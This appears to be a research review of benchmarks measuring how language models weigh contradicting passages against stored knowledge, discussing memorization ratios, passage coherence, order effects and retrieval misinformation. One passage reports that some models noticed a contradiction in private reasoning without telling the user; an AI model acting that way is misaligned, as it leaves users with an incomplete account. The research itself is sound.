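# How receptive text-only language models are to evidence that contradicts them: WikiContradict and related benchmarks

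## Stored knowledge, supplied text and how receptiveness is measured

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or from text supplied in its prompt, the input it responds to, and the two sometimes disagree. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of contradictions in language data, gives the example of a question about who currently runs Amazon Web Services. The model learned in training that it was Andy Jassy, but a passage in the prompt states that Matt Garman has been chief executive since June 2024.

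Receptiveness is the rate at which a model adopts the answer in the supplied text when that text contradicts its stored knowledge. Published findings on it look inconsistent. Liu and Roth list some studies in which models rely too heavily on memory and others in which they mostly follow the passage. Another claim, made in 2025, is that text-only models are highly receptive, while multimodal models, which also take images as input, tend to keep to their stored knowledge. The source cited for this claim is WikiContradict, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) based on Wikipedia passages that contradict each other. Results depend heavily on what kind of conflict the researchers set up and which answers they counted.

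### Kinds of conflict

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights, with no supporting text in the prompt. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterwards. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this by using a search component to add passages from an outside source to the prompt. The weights do not change, so they still hold the old answer when the model reads the new passage. For this reason, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, regard conflicts between the two as inevitable in RAG.

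Their survey sorts conflicts by where the two answers come from. A context-memory conflict is between a passage in the prompt and the model's parametric knowledge, as with Garman and Jassy. An inter-context conflict is between two or more passages in the prompt. WikiContradict mainly tests inter-context conflict, which a model can face without having stored any answer to the question. How a model handles two disagreeing passages therefore does not by itself measure its receptiveness.

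Intra-memory conflict is a conflict between pieces of knowledge stored in a model's weights. It causes the model to answer the same question differently when the wording changes. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes it mainly to contradictory information in the training data and identifies only two notable earlier studies of it. It matters for measuring receptiveness because a model with two competing stored answers has no single answer for a passage to contradict.

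### Why neither extreme is desirable

Xu and colleagues give two main causes of context-memory conflict, which require opposite behaviour from a model. One is the passage of time. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the men's football world championship. The sentence "Argentina are the world champions" was true from 2022 until Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. A model that learned the old fact should accept a passage reporting the new one.

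The other cause is misinformation, which can reach the prompt through a polluted web page or text that an attacker has planted. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write false passages for their experiments. One states that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's official website as proof. A model will accept both the football result and the false capital if it adopts every supplied answer, and reject both if it always keeps its own answer.

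*HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark of biomedical questions, measures two failures separately. To measure over-reliance on parametric knowledge, it takes the questions a model gets wrong without a passage and computes the share it still gets wrong when given a correct one. To measure vulnerability to misleading context, it takes the questions the model gets right without a passage and computes the share it gets wrong when given an incorrect one. Most studies of receptiveness record only whether the answer moved towards the passage, so whether a high figure is good depends on whether the passage was true.

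### Establishing the stored answer

A passage can contradict a model's stored knowledge only if the model has stored something about the subject. Models differ in what they have stored, so Xu and colleagues advise selecting test questions for each model that match its own knowledge.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the most widely used measure of receptiveness in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They checked indirectly what a model had stored, by keeping the questions it answered correctly when given the original passage, and then altered the passage. The model may have taken a correct answer from the original passage, so the answer is weak evidence that the model had stored it. This matters less for the part of their test that reused questions from the model's own training set.

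Xie and colleagues asked the model each question without a passage to get its stored, or closed-book, answer. They also had it write out the background supporting that answer. They discarded replies of "Unknown", which made up 11.0% of ChatGPT's replies on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about named people, places and works. They kept wrong answers, reasoning that false beliefs are stored in the weights just as true ones are. This greatly affects the test's contents, because when a model's answer was wrong, the contradicting passage supported the correct one. GPT-4 answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrongly.

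*CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with over 550,000 question-answer pairs, kept only questions that a model answered correctly both with and without supporting evidence. In its tests, a model that changes its stored answer is therefore nearly always abandoning a correct one.

A single closed-book answer may be a guess, so most recent studies also check that it is firm. Xie and colleagues used two checks. For the entailment check, a separate model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, confirmed that each passage supported its answer. Its judgements were 99% accurate on 200 examples that the researchers inspected by hand. For the consistency check, they gave the tested model its own written background as evidence and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question. ChatGPT changed its answer in 4.7% of PopQA cases and Vicuna-33B,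 an open model, in 16.6%.

The filters remove a great deal, and not the same amount for every model:

| PopQA questions remaining after each step | ChatGPT | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 14,267 | 14,267 |
| Model gives a usable closed-book answer | 12,435 | 14,219 |
| Model's own background supports its answer | 9,359 | 9,177 |
| Model repeats its answer when shown that background | 8,920 | 7,624 |
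| Contradicting passage supports the contradicting answer | 7,949 | 3,787 |

ChatGPT's final test covers 56% of the original questions and Vicuna-33B's covers 27%, so a difference in receptiveness between the two could come partly from which questions remained for each model. A model that repeats whatever it reads would also pass the consistency check easily, even if it had stored the answer only weakly.

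Asking the model several times without any evidence avoids that gap. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) count an answer as stored only if the model gives it across several paraphrases of the prompt and also rejects the contrary answer. They add the rejection test because models tend to agree with whatever position a yes-or-no question suggests (sycophancy). They do not think their procedure removes this problem entirely, and they treat the resulting set as a lower bound on what the model has stored. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) sampled five closed-book answers to each question and kept the question only when all five agreed. They worked with multimodal models, but their check applies equally to text.

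The closed-book question should also come in a separate session. In Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 followed contradicting sentences 98.4% of the time when they were shown alone and 84.0% of the time when the same sentences came after the model's own answer in the conversation. Eliciting the stored answer and testing it in one conversation would therefore lower the rate at which the model follows the supplied text.

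### Scoring the answer

After establishing that a model has a firm stored answer, the researcher supplies a passage that contradicts it. Entity substitution creates this passage by replacing the answer's name in a real passage with another name. Counter-memory is instead a new passage, usually written by a language model, that supports the contradicting answer throughout. Longpre and colleagues used substitution. In their example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage is altered to say that it declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. "Germany" is the stored answer and "Taiwan" is the contradicting one. They put any other reply in a third group, "Other".

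They compute each group's share of all the test questions. Su and colleagues call the first two shares the Original Answer Ratio (OAR) and the Counter Answer Ratio (CAR), and both teams combine them into the memorization ratio:

OAR = stored answers ÷ all questions

CAR = contradicting answers ÷ all questions

Memorization ratio = OAR ÷ (OAR + CAR)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving its stored answer to 12, the contradicting answer to 78 and some other answer to 10. Its OAR is 12% and its CAR is 78%. The memorization ratio leaves out the 10 other answers, so it is 12 ÷ 90, or 13.3%. A low ratio indicates high receptiveness because it means the model seldom gave its stored answer instead of the contradicting one.

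The 10 "neither" answers have dropped out of that last figure. With so few of them little is lost, but the ratio would look the same if there were many more. Three invented models show this:

| Answers to 100 questions | Stored (OAR) | Contradicting (CAR) | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 78 | 10 | 12/90 = 13.3% |
| Model B | 6 | 39 | 55 | 6/45 = 13.3% |
| Model C | 2 | 18 | 80 | 2/20 = 10.0% |

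Models A and B have the same ratio, although A adopts the passage's answer twice as often. Model C has the lowest ratio and so appears the most receptive, but it adopts the passage's answer on fewer than one in five questions.

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues tested an extractive reader, a model that can answer only by copying a stretch of the passage. Its memorization ratio was close to zero, as expected, because the substitution had removed the stored answer from the passage. But at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on news questions unlike its training data, it gave neither the stored answer nor the substitute. It had answered all of these questions correctly before the substitution, so the conflict had affected it in a way the ratio doesn't measure. Newer models show the effect too. When Xie and colleagues gave Google's PaLM2 only contradicting passages on a set of true-or-false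 reasoning questions, its memorization ratio was 18.1%, which suggests that it followed the passage about 82% of the time. But it also chose "Uncertain" for 22.6% of the questions. When those are counted, the share of questions on which it adopted the contradicting answer falls to about 63%.

Some answers scored as "neither" are variants of the stored or substituted answer. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, so when the stored answer was "the Houston Astros" and the model wrote "the astros", they counted the reply as Other. They inspected 40 Other replies from one type of substitution and found that about a fifth were variants of the stored or substituted name. Nearly half were names the model had made up.

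Two later studies also account for the third group, the "neither" answers. Jeripity Venkata excludes them from his main analysis, then repeats it twice, counting them all first as holding to memory and then as following the passage. The share holding to memory would be between 12% and 22% for Model A, but between 2% and 82% for Model C, which shows that Model C's ratio is based on a small share of its answers. Lee and colleagues keep every retained question in the denominator and count a model as following the evidence only if three separate responses all give the evidence's answer. Their rate is therefore conservative and not directly comparable with one minus a memorization ratio.

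### Missing knowledge that looks like receptiveness

A model that never stored a fact will usually repeat what the passage states. If such questions stay in the test, these answers count as receptiveness even though the passage contradicted nothing the model had stored. For example, a model might have stored 40 of 100 facts. On those 40 questions it keeps its own answer 20 times and adopts the passage's answer 20 times, and on the other 60 it copies the passage every time. Its memorization ratio is 20% over all 100 questions, but 50% over the 40 where there was a conflict.

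*Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes a closed-book audit of a small model on 1,386 usable items from FaithEval, a test of whether models keep to the text they receive. The model failed to produce either candidate answer on 1,131 items (82%) and recalled the correct answer on 175. This may help studies of how models use documents, since memory interferes less, but a score on the full set would be very little use for measuring how the model treats evidence against its own knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a recall test on 31 models and likewise found that some small models that almost never gave the supposedly stored answer under conflict had not stored it.

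*Hidden Commitment* describes its audit as a proxy and warns that failed recall does not prove the knowledge is absent, because a model may miss a name under one wording and produce it under another. A strict recall filter will therefore discard some genuine conflicts, probably those where the stored answer is weakest and the model would have accepted the passage most readily. If so, a very strict filter may understate receptiveness, while a lax one overstates it.

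### Multiple choice and free answers

The answer format also affects the result. Xie and colleagues started with free-answer questions but switched to multiple choice for scoring, because a single free reply can contain both the stored and the contradicting answer. Their models chose between the stored answer, the contradicting answer and "Uncertain". Su and colleagues recorded the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, which ruled out hedged or rambling replies.

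Sun and colleagues also switched because of a problem with grading. WikiContradict, one of their sources of questions, uses a language model to grade free-text answers, and they observed that such a grader tends to rely on its stored knowledge when the reference answer contradicts it. A conflict between memory and text can therefore distort the scoring as well as the answer.

Multiple choice brings difficulties too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, a 2025 paper on testing in general, reports that models can often pick the right option in popular benchmarks without seeing the question, and that the rankings of several models change significantly when they have to write their own answers. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which tests multimodal models on partly corrupted inputs, listing the options raised accuracy by 25 to 60 percentage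 points. When the right response was to decline to answer, models scored 57–72% with options and 8–22% without, since picking a ready-made refusal is easier than composing one. These figures measure accuracy, not receptiveness, but they are relevant to the "neither" group, whose size will depend on whether the test offers "Uncertain" as a choice.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested text-only models on prompts where a passage contradicted the model's stored answer, and scored the same prompts in two ways. In one, the model wrote a few words freely and the researchers searched them for either candidate name. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two names, which forces a choice. Across models, the two methods agreed almost perfectly on how often the stored answer won (a correlation of about 0.98) but less well on how often the passage's answer won (about 0.73),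 mainly because a model writing freely sometimes gives a third answer, which the forced choice cannot record. Measured receptiveness therefore depends more on the scoring method than measured reliance on stored answers does. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a larger gap between the two methods in models without instruction training, on facts that had changed over time. Its main results compare candidate probabilities. When the same models wrote freely, they mostly produced definitions or other text that named no candidate, and none of the methods for steering them towards the newer fact consistently got them to state it.

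Comparing probabilities still differs from multiple choice in that the model never sees a list of candidates. A list puts the stored answer in the prompt beside the contradicting one. This might lower receptiveness, given how much GPT-5.5's rate fell once its own answer had appeared in the conversation. However, that experiment also made the model commit to its answer, which a list does not do.

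## When the only passage contradicts the model

The simplest test of receptiveness gives a model one passage that contradicts its stored answer, and no other evidence. Longpre and colleagues ran this test in 2021 and concluded that models rely too heavily on memory. Two years later Xie and colleagues ran a version of it and called models "highly receptive" to outside evidence. The two studies used different models and different methods of writing the contradicting passage. Xie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the passages.

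### Swapping a name in a real passage

Longpre and colleagues started with questions paired with passages containing the answers. They used name-recognition software to find the questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage. In the main version of the test, the replacement was a random answer of the same type from the same set of questions. For a question about who you meet at the gates of heaven, the replacement changed the guard in the passage from Saint Peter to the fashion designer Mary Quant.

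Their main model was T5, a Google model that writes out its answer. They trained one version on Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. In training, a search component supplied a single passage for each question, and that passage might not contain the answer. In the test, the model received a passage that had contained the answer before the name was swapped.

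The version trained on Natural Questions gave its stored answer up to 20% of the time, and the version trained on NewsQA up to 75%. The Natural Questions version still rarely gave the substituted name more than half the time, because many of its replies matched neither name. Jeripity Venkata attributes a figure of 47% across seven models to this study, but Longpre and colleagues report no such average.

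The model kept its stored answer mostly when that answer had appeared in training. For the Natural Questions version, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on the training questions themselves, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in training, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The last figure may be low more because the model didn't know those answers than because it was receptive to the passage.

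Larger models kept their original answers more often. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion. Longpre and colleagues saw no sign of the rise slowing, and noted that much larger language models already existed. On that trend, a model like GPT-4 should have kept its original answers very often.

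The passages used in training also affected how much the model relied on memory. It relied on memory more when the search component supplied less relevant passages, and less when every training passage contained the answer. Presumably, a model trained with many useless passages learns to answer without them.

This suggested a remedy. Longpre and colleagues took the training passages that contained the right answer, made copies with the name swapped, and added these to the training set with the new name marked as correct. The additions came to 25% of the original set. A model cannot get such examples right from memory, so it has to read. The results for the Natural Questions version were:

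| Questions | Memorization ratio, before → after | Correct answers with unaltered passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New questions, familiar answers | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New questions, unfamiliar answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The model lost accuracy only on the questions it had trained on, where memory had helped. It improved on unfamiliar material, so its tendency to favor memory over the passage had been causing wrong answers even when no passage contradicted it.

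### The clues a swapped name leaves behind

Xie and colleagues tested eight models that were not trained for any particular question set: ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2 and five open models from the Qwen, Llama2 and Vicuna families. Besides PopQA, they used StrategyQA, which has 2,290 true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether an NBA game could fit within the length of the Six-Day War.

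On PopQA they first repeated the older method, which takes the background a model wrote in support of its own answer and swaps the answer's name for a random one of the same type. In their example, the original text gives Washington D.C. as the capital of the United States and mentions the Washington Monument. After the swap it reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." When asked for the capital city of the USA, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C.

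The program replaced only the exact string "Washington D.C.", so the "Washington" in the monument's name stayed. The sentence now gives London as the capital but still contains a clue to the original answer. The phrase "USA's capital" also suggests Washington, but any passage making this false claim would need a similar phrase, whereas the monument would have no reason to be there if London were the capital. A human reader would probably take the sentence for an editing mistake and answer Washington too. The altered First World War passage that Longpre and colleagues used has the same defect. Taiwan replaces Germany, but the date of the American declaration of war, April 6, 1917, remains.

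Xie and colleagues found, as the 2021 study had, that models given passages of this kind tended to keep their stored answers. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 did so most often.

They then replaced the edited passages with new ones. For each question they wrote a one-sentence claim that contradicted the stored answer, and asked ChatGPT for a short piece of evidence supporting it. They allowed ChatGPT to invent content but told it to make the result as realistic as possible. When the stored answer was right, the claim was false. For example, one model correctly named Vivaldi as the composer of the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, and the contradicting claim named Yasunori Mitsuda, who writes music for video games. Swapping the names in a passage about Vivaldi would have placed Mitsuda in eighteenth-century Venice. ChatGPT's passage instead invents several months of studying Italian opera, a premiere at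 La Scala in 2019, and an interview in which Mitsuda explains how a director approached him.

When a model's stored answer was wrong, the contradicting claim was true. For example, one model's stored answer was that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly credited Otto Preminger. The overall result combines corrections like this one with cases where a false passage misled the model, as the Mitsuda passage did.

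When given only one of these passages, the models mostly abandoned their stored answers on both question sets, even though the prompt told them to choose an answer according to the given information "and your knowledge". In a pilot with 1,000 questions, the models were equally receptive to passages written by GPT-4, so the effect did not depend on ChatGPT's style in particular.

Xie and colleagues inspected 50 of the cases in which a model had kept its original answer, and attributed 34 of them to problems with the question or the passage. Some questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, a passage calling *The Fly* a romance film does not rule out that it is also science fiction horror. Other questions gave the answer away, such as one asking which sport was played at EuroBasket 1953. In other cases, the passage contradicted common sense. One claims that snow is black, but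 then explains that its crystals reflect all colours equally, "resulting in a white appearance". It is fair to set aside the ambiguous questions, but the snow case is harder to dismiss, because a model that rejects this claim has kept its stored answer despite a contradicting passage, which is what the test was meant to detect.

### How much coherence explains

Xie and colleagues conclude that earlier models seemed to resist contradicting evidence because the passages they were given were incoherent. The PopQA comparison supports this conclusion well, because the same models became far more receptive when the passages changed. It also rules out the simplest alternative, that chat models are just more receptive than T5, because the chat models also resisted swapped passages.

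One of the 2021 experiments by Longpre and colleagues is consistent with this. It used deliberately absurd swaps, in which the new answer was of a different type from the old. When a name or other text replaced a date or number, the memorization ratio was at least 83% on questions with familiar answers.

The confidence results are also consistent with this, although the two teams measured confidence differently. T5 became less confident after an ordinary swap on 74% of its training questions. Xie and colleagues examined 1,000 questions on which Llama2-7B had adopted the answer given in a generated passage, and the model assigned that answer a probability of at least 95% on 91.3% of them.

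Coherence does not fully explain the 2021 results. Human graders judged that the substituted name fit grammatically in 84% of ordinary swaps, compared with 98% for the original passages. When asked to mark the answer in the altered passage, they chose the substituted name 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the right name in the originals. Most swapped passages were therefore readable and clear, even if somewhat odd. The same kind of swap produced a ratio of 29.5% on questions from training and 1.5% on questions with unfamiliar answers. A leftover clue can lead a model back only to an answer it has learned. The remedy, training the model on more swapped passages, taught it to follow them without making any passage more coherent.

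The generated passages differ from the swapped ones in more than coherence. They can repeat the false answer, invent sources for it and explain away objections. Xie and colleagues describe checking that each generated passage supported its answer, but mention no such check for the swapped ones. They use the phrase "coherent and convincing", but their experiment does not separate the effects of coherence and convincingness. Separating them would require comparing passages that have no leftover clues and no supporting detail with detailed passages that still contain a clue. Jeripity Venkata also attributes the gap between the two studies to coherence, but acknowledges that his experiments did not vary it.

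Models that have strongly memorized an answer seem less likely to follow a contradicting passage when it was made by swapping the answer in an existing text than when it is well written. The size of this difference also depends on how the model was trained.

### Where the figure of 96% comes from

Later summaries include figures for this receptiveness. Jeripity Venkata, for instance, writes that models in the 2023 study updated their answers about 96% of the time when they had a single source. Xie and colleagues show their single-passage results in a chart, without giving percentages in the text. The 96% figure most likely comes from a different experiment in the same paper, which varied the number of passages on each side. When ChatGPT saw two passages against its stored answer and none supporting it, its memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7%, and 100 minus 3.7 is 96.3.

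If so, the figure describes one model on one set of questions, with two contradicting passages. GPT-4's ratio in the same condition was 8.9%, which would make it about 91% receptive. The other six models ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On StrategyQA the picture is less uniform, and Vicuna-7B's ratio reached 44.9%, so that it kept its stored answer nearly as often as it gave it up. (Very few replies on PopQA were "Uncertain" in this condition, 0.2% for ChatGPT and 0.8% for GPT-4, so the ratio hides little there.)

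Two passages may also change a model's answer more often than one would. In the same experiment, Xie and colleagues found that models tend to choose the answer that more passages support, though this part of the study used Wikipedia text as well as generated text. The 96% is therefore reasonable evidence that ChatGPT in 2023 readily changed its answer when everything in the prompt contradicted it, but it does not measure the effect of a single passage and is not an average over models.

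### A larger test with three causes of conflict

In 2024, Su and colleagues repeated the single-passage test with twelve open models from the Gemma, Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen1.5 families, ranging from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark, *CONFLICTBANK*, is far larger than the earlier sets. They took 2,863,205 facts from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, using only the 100 most common kinds of relation, such as a person's employer or an award they received. For each fact, they wrote a plain claim and three versions that contradict it. They then used Llama-3-70B to write a passage supporting each claim, in the style of a news report, a Wikipedia entry or a book.

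The three contradicting versions represent different causes of conflict. Su and colleagues illustrate them with the actress Anne Hathaway, who received a Primetime Emmy Award:

- **Misinformation** replaces the fact with a false one. A news report announces that the actress has won the Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, for her first novel.
- **Temporal conflict** adds a date in the future, so that the claim reads as an update. She wins the Hugo Award on 20 April 2033.
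- **Semantic conflict** gives the name to someone else. The Anne Hathaway who wins the Hugo Award is now an American writer.

The researchers discarded Llama's refusals and any passages that an automatic check found did not support their claim. This left 7,453,853 pairs of claim and passage. About two million of these state the original fact, so about 5.5 million contradict it. A further check kept only the facts for which all three contradicting passages clearly conflicted with the original passage, leaving 553,117 test questions.

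With a single contradicting passage, every model had a memorization ratio below 50% for every cause of conflict. Su and colleagues describe models as "highly receptive to external evidence" when it is the only evidence available. Xie and colleagues use the same wording with the same condition. The condition matters because both teams found that the ratio rises sharply when a supporting passage is added.

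A ratio below 50% is a low bar for "highly", since a model could keep its stored answer in 49 of every 100 decided cases and still meet it. The paper gives a more informative number for one model. Su and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-4B further on only the benchmark passages that state the original facts, then showed it a contradicting passage. It gave the contradicting answer 97.5% of the time, so the further training had not made it resistant. When a third of the training text contradicted the original facts, the rate was 98.4%.

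The models' stored answers were all correct in this test, whereas many were wrong in the 2023 study. Models accepted the contradicting passage in both, so recognising a better answer cannot fully explain their receptiveness.

The results for different kinds of conflict need more caution, because some of what the benchmark counts as abandoning a stored answer is a choice between two answers that could both be true. The test question, "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?", specifies neither the year nor which Anne Hathaway. An Emmy in 2010 is compatible with a Hugo in 2033, and more obviously with a Hugo for a different person. Ratios were lowest for semantic conflicts, and Su and colleagues suggest that conflicts that seem reasonable confuse models more than plain factual errors. Another possible explanation is that a model can accept such a passage without rejecting its stored fact. Only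 the misinformation passages resemble the ones from 2023, and even those can be compatible with the original, since an actress can win two awards.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. When Jeripity Venkata ran a similar test in 2026, the leading commercial models followed a lone contradicting statement even more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time, though Llama 4 Maverick did so less often.

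Newer models look less compliant in a second test from 2026. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five current models the questions and passages from the 2023 study, items from FaithEval, and a new set on psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that all five models repeatedly answered correctly without a passage. The models adopted the passage's answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval, whose passages make openly false claims. But GPT and Claude kept their stored answers more often than Gemini and the two open models.

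The studies counted different questions, but that can explain only part of this. Jeripity Venkata included questions that the models got wrong without a passage, nearly half of the questions in Claude's case, and a passage can easily change a weak answer. Yet Claude followed the contradicting statement 98.7% of the time even on the best-known subjects in his study. The form of the answer may matter more. His prompt was just a statement followed by a question, while Luo and colleagues listed options and asked for a justification of two to four sentences before the final choice.

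In their justifications, models pointed out that the passage was wrong only about a third of the time, but every model was much more likely to keep its stored answer when it did. A firmly stored fact would make both more likely, so this does not show that noticing the conflict causes a model to keep its answer. Gemini and the open models also flagged the conflict noticeably more often in their private reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. A model that simply repeats the passage may therefore have noticed the contradiction without telling the user.

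## When supporting and contradicting passages appear together

A search component usually returns several passages, and some may agree with the model's stored answer. When Xie and colleagues added a passage supporting that answer, models that had readily abandoned it began to keep it about half the time or more. The researchers call this a strong confirmation bias.

### Changing the balance of passages

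The supporting passage was the background that the tested model had written for its own closed-book answer. Xie and colleagues put it beside ChatGPT's contradicting passage, in random order, and asked the question again. They then varied the number of passages on each side, up to two against two. The memorization ratios on PopQA were:

| Passages supporting the stored answer | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
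|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% | 96.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% | 98.6% |
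| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% | 99.1% |

Adding one supporting passage to two contradicting ones raised GPT-4's ratio from 8.9% to 50.3%. With one passage on each side, the ratio was 65.4%.

The rise from 8.9% to 65.4% overstates the influence of memory. A model with no stored answer would choose each answer about half the time when shown one passage for each, so the baseline should be 50%. Against that baseline, GPT-4 clearly favours its stored answer, five models slightly favour theirs, and ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B favour the other answer. On StrategyQA's true-or-false questions, some models favoured their stored answers more strongly, with ratios of 72.8% for GPT-4 and 84.5% for Llama2-7B, but ChatGPT's ratio was 50.0%.

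The models' answers depended more on which answer most of the passages supported than on which answer the models had stored. ChatGPT's ratio was 30.0% when one of three passages supported its stored answer and 86.2% when two did. GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B followed the majority least, keeping their stored answers about half the time when only one of three passages supported them.

GPT-4's ratio also rose from 65.4% when one of two passages supported the stored answer to 75.4% when two of four did. The majority effect cannot explain this, because half the passages were supporting in both cases. A fixed leaning towards the stored answer cannot explain it either, because if the model gave every passage equal weight, the extra passages would cancel out and the ratio would not change. Xie and colleagues conclude that the bias grows as supporting evidence accumulates, which would mean that each supporting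 passage counts for more than each contradicting one.

The ratio did not rise in every case, however. PaLM2's fell slightly on PopQA, and those of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama2-7B barely changed on StrategyQA. The larger sets also included human-written text that supported the correct answer, so it supported the model's stored answer when the model was right and contradicted it when the model was wrong. Going from two passages to four therefore changed the quality of the passages as well as their number.

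### Which passage comes first

The figures above average over random orders. Xie and colleagues also fixed the order for four models, with one passage on each side:

| Memorization ratio | PopQA, supporting passage first | PopQA, contradicting passage first | StrategyQA, supporting passage first | StrategyQA, contradicting passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | 59.5% | 42.2% |
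| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 70.5% |
| PaLM2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

On PopQA, Llama2-7B mostly chose whichever answer came last. Its ratio of 58.4% in random order looks like a mild preference for memory, but it is an average of 33.3% and 82.8%. ChatGPT leaned towards the first passage instead, and GPT-4 hardly moved. Order sensitivity is not a fixed trait of a model either, since Llama2-7B showed almost none on StrategyQA. (GPT-4's ratio in random order was 61.9% in this experiment and 65.4% in the other, so a difference of three or four points means little.)

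Newer models are still sensitive to order. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) gave six open models one correct and one incorrect document for each of the 920 yes-or-no questions in *HealthContradict*. Reversing the order of the documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, averaging 82.5%, compared with 71.4% when it came second. By contrast, the small model in *Hidden Commitment* followed the second document about half the time in either order. Because the size and direction of the effect are unpredictable, using only one order in a test can make an effect of position look like a preference about content. WikiContradict also checks for this problem.

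### Passages that answer nothing

Search results often include text that has no bearing on the question. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of such text using passages that ranked highly in a search but did not concern anything named in the question. Given only one such passage, ChatGPT gave its stored answer 9.8% of the time and chose "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama2-7B gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. Both models had passed the checks for a firm stored answer on these questions, so an irrelevant passage was enough to displace it.

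Irrelevant text did less harm when a supporting and a contradicting passage were also present. Going from one irrelevant passage to three left ChatGPT's answers almost unchanged. Llama2-7B gave irrelevant answers more often (13.1%, up from 2.6%) and the contradicting answer less often (27.8%, down from 33.6%). Its memorization ratio rose slightly, from 65.4% to 67.9%, even though it also gave its stored answer less often.

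### Conflicting figures in *CONFLICTBANK*

Su and colleagues repeated the test with one supporting and one contradicting passage on their twelve open models. They write that every model's memorization ratio exceeded 50%, and they too call this strong confirmation bias. But this contradicts the ratios they give for Llama2-70B when comparing causes of conflict in the same results, which are 9.45% for misinformation, 7.77% for temporal conflict and 3.73% for semantic conflict.

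The order experiment gives reason to doubt the three low figures, which average 7.0%. With the contradicting passage placed nearest the question, Llama2-70B had an average ratio of 38.97%. A random mix of the two orders could average 7.0% only if the ratio in the opposite order were below zero, which is impossible. The low figures probably come from the single-passage test, where ratios of this size are normal.

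The claim that all models exceed 50% is consistent with the rest of the paper, which reports a two-passage ratio of 67.52% for Llama3-70B. Llama2-70B could exceed 50% only if its ratio were above 61% when the supporting passage was nearest the question. The gap between the two orders would then be at least 22 points, which may well be larger than the model's overall preference for its stored answer.

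Some of the preference also comes from vague questions, like the one about Anne Hathaway's award. When Su and colleagues added the year or a description of the person, Llama3-70B's ratio fell from 67.52% to 8.31%. The model had mostly been answering vague questions with the better-known fact, rather than rejecting the contradicting passage.

The passages can also reveal the stored answer. One was meant to show that the engineer Daniel Rousse worked for the Technical University of Liberec. It says that he earned his doctorate there and is now a professor at the École de technologie supérieure, the stored answer. Reviewers found only this one ambiguous case among 200, so such cases are unlikely to explain much of the result.

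### Up to a hundred passages

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied systems closer to a real search engine. Their main model, Fusion-in-Decoder, is built on T5. It processes each passage separately with the question, then uses them all together to write the answer. They trained versions on different numbers of Wikipedia passages, each about 100 words long.

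They first replaced the answer in every passage, as Longpre and colleagues had done with one. On Natural Questions, the model relied on memory far less when its training passages had usually contained the answer:

| Passages per question, in training and in the test | Questions whose passages contained the answer before the swap | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% |
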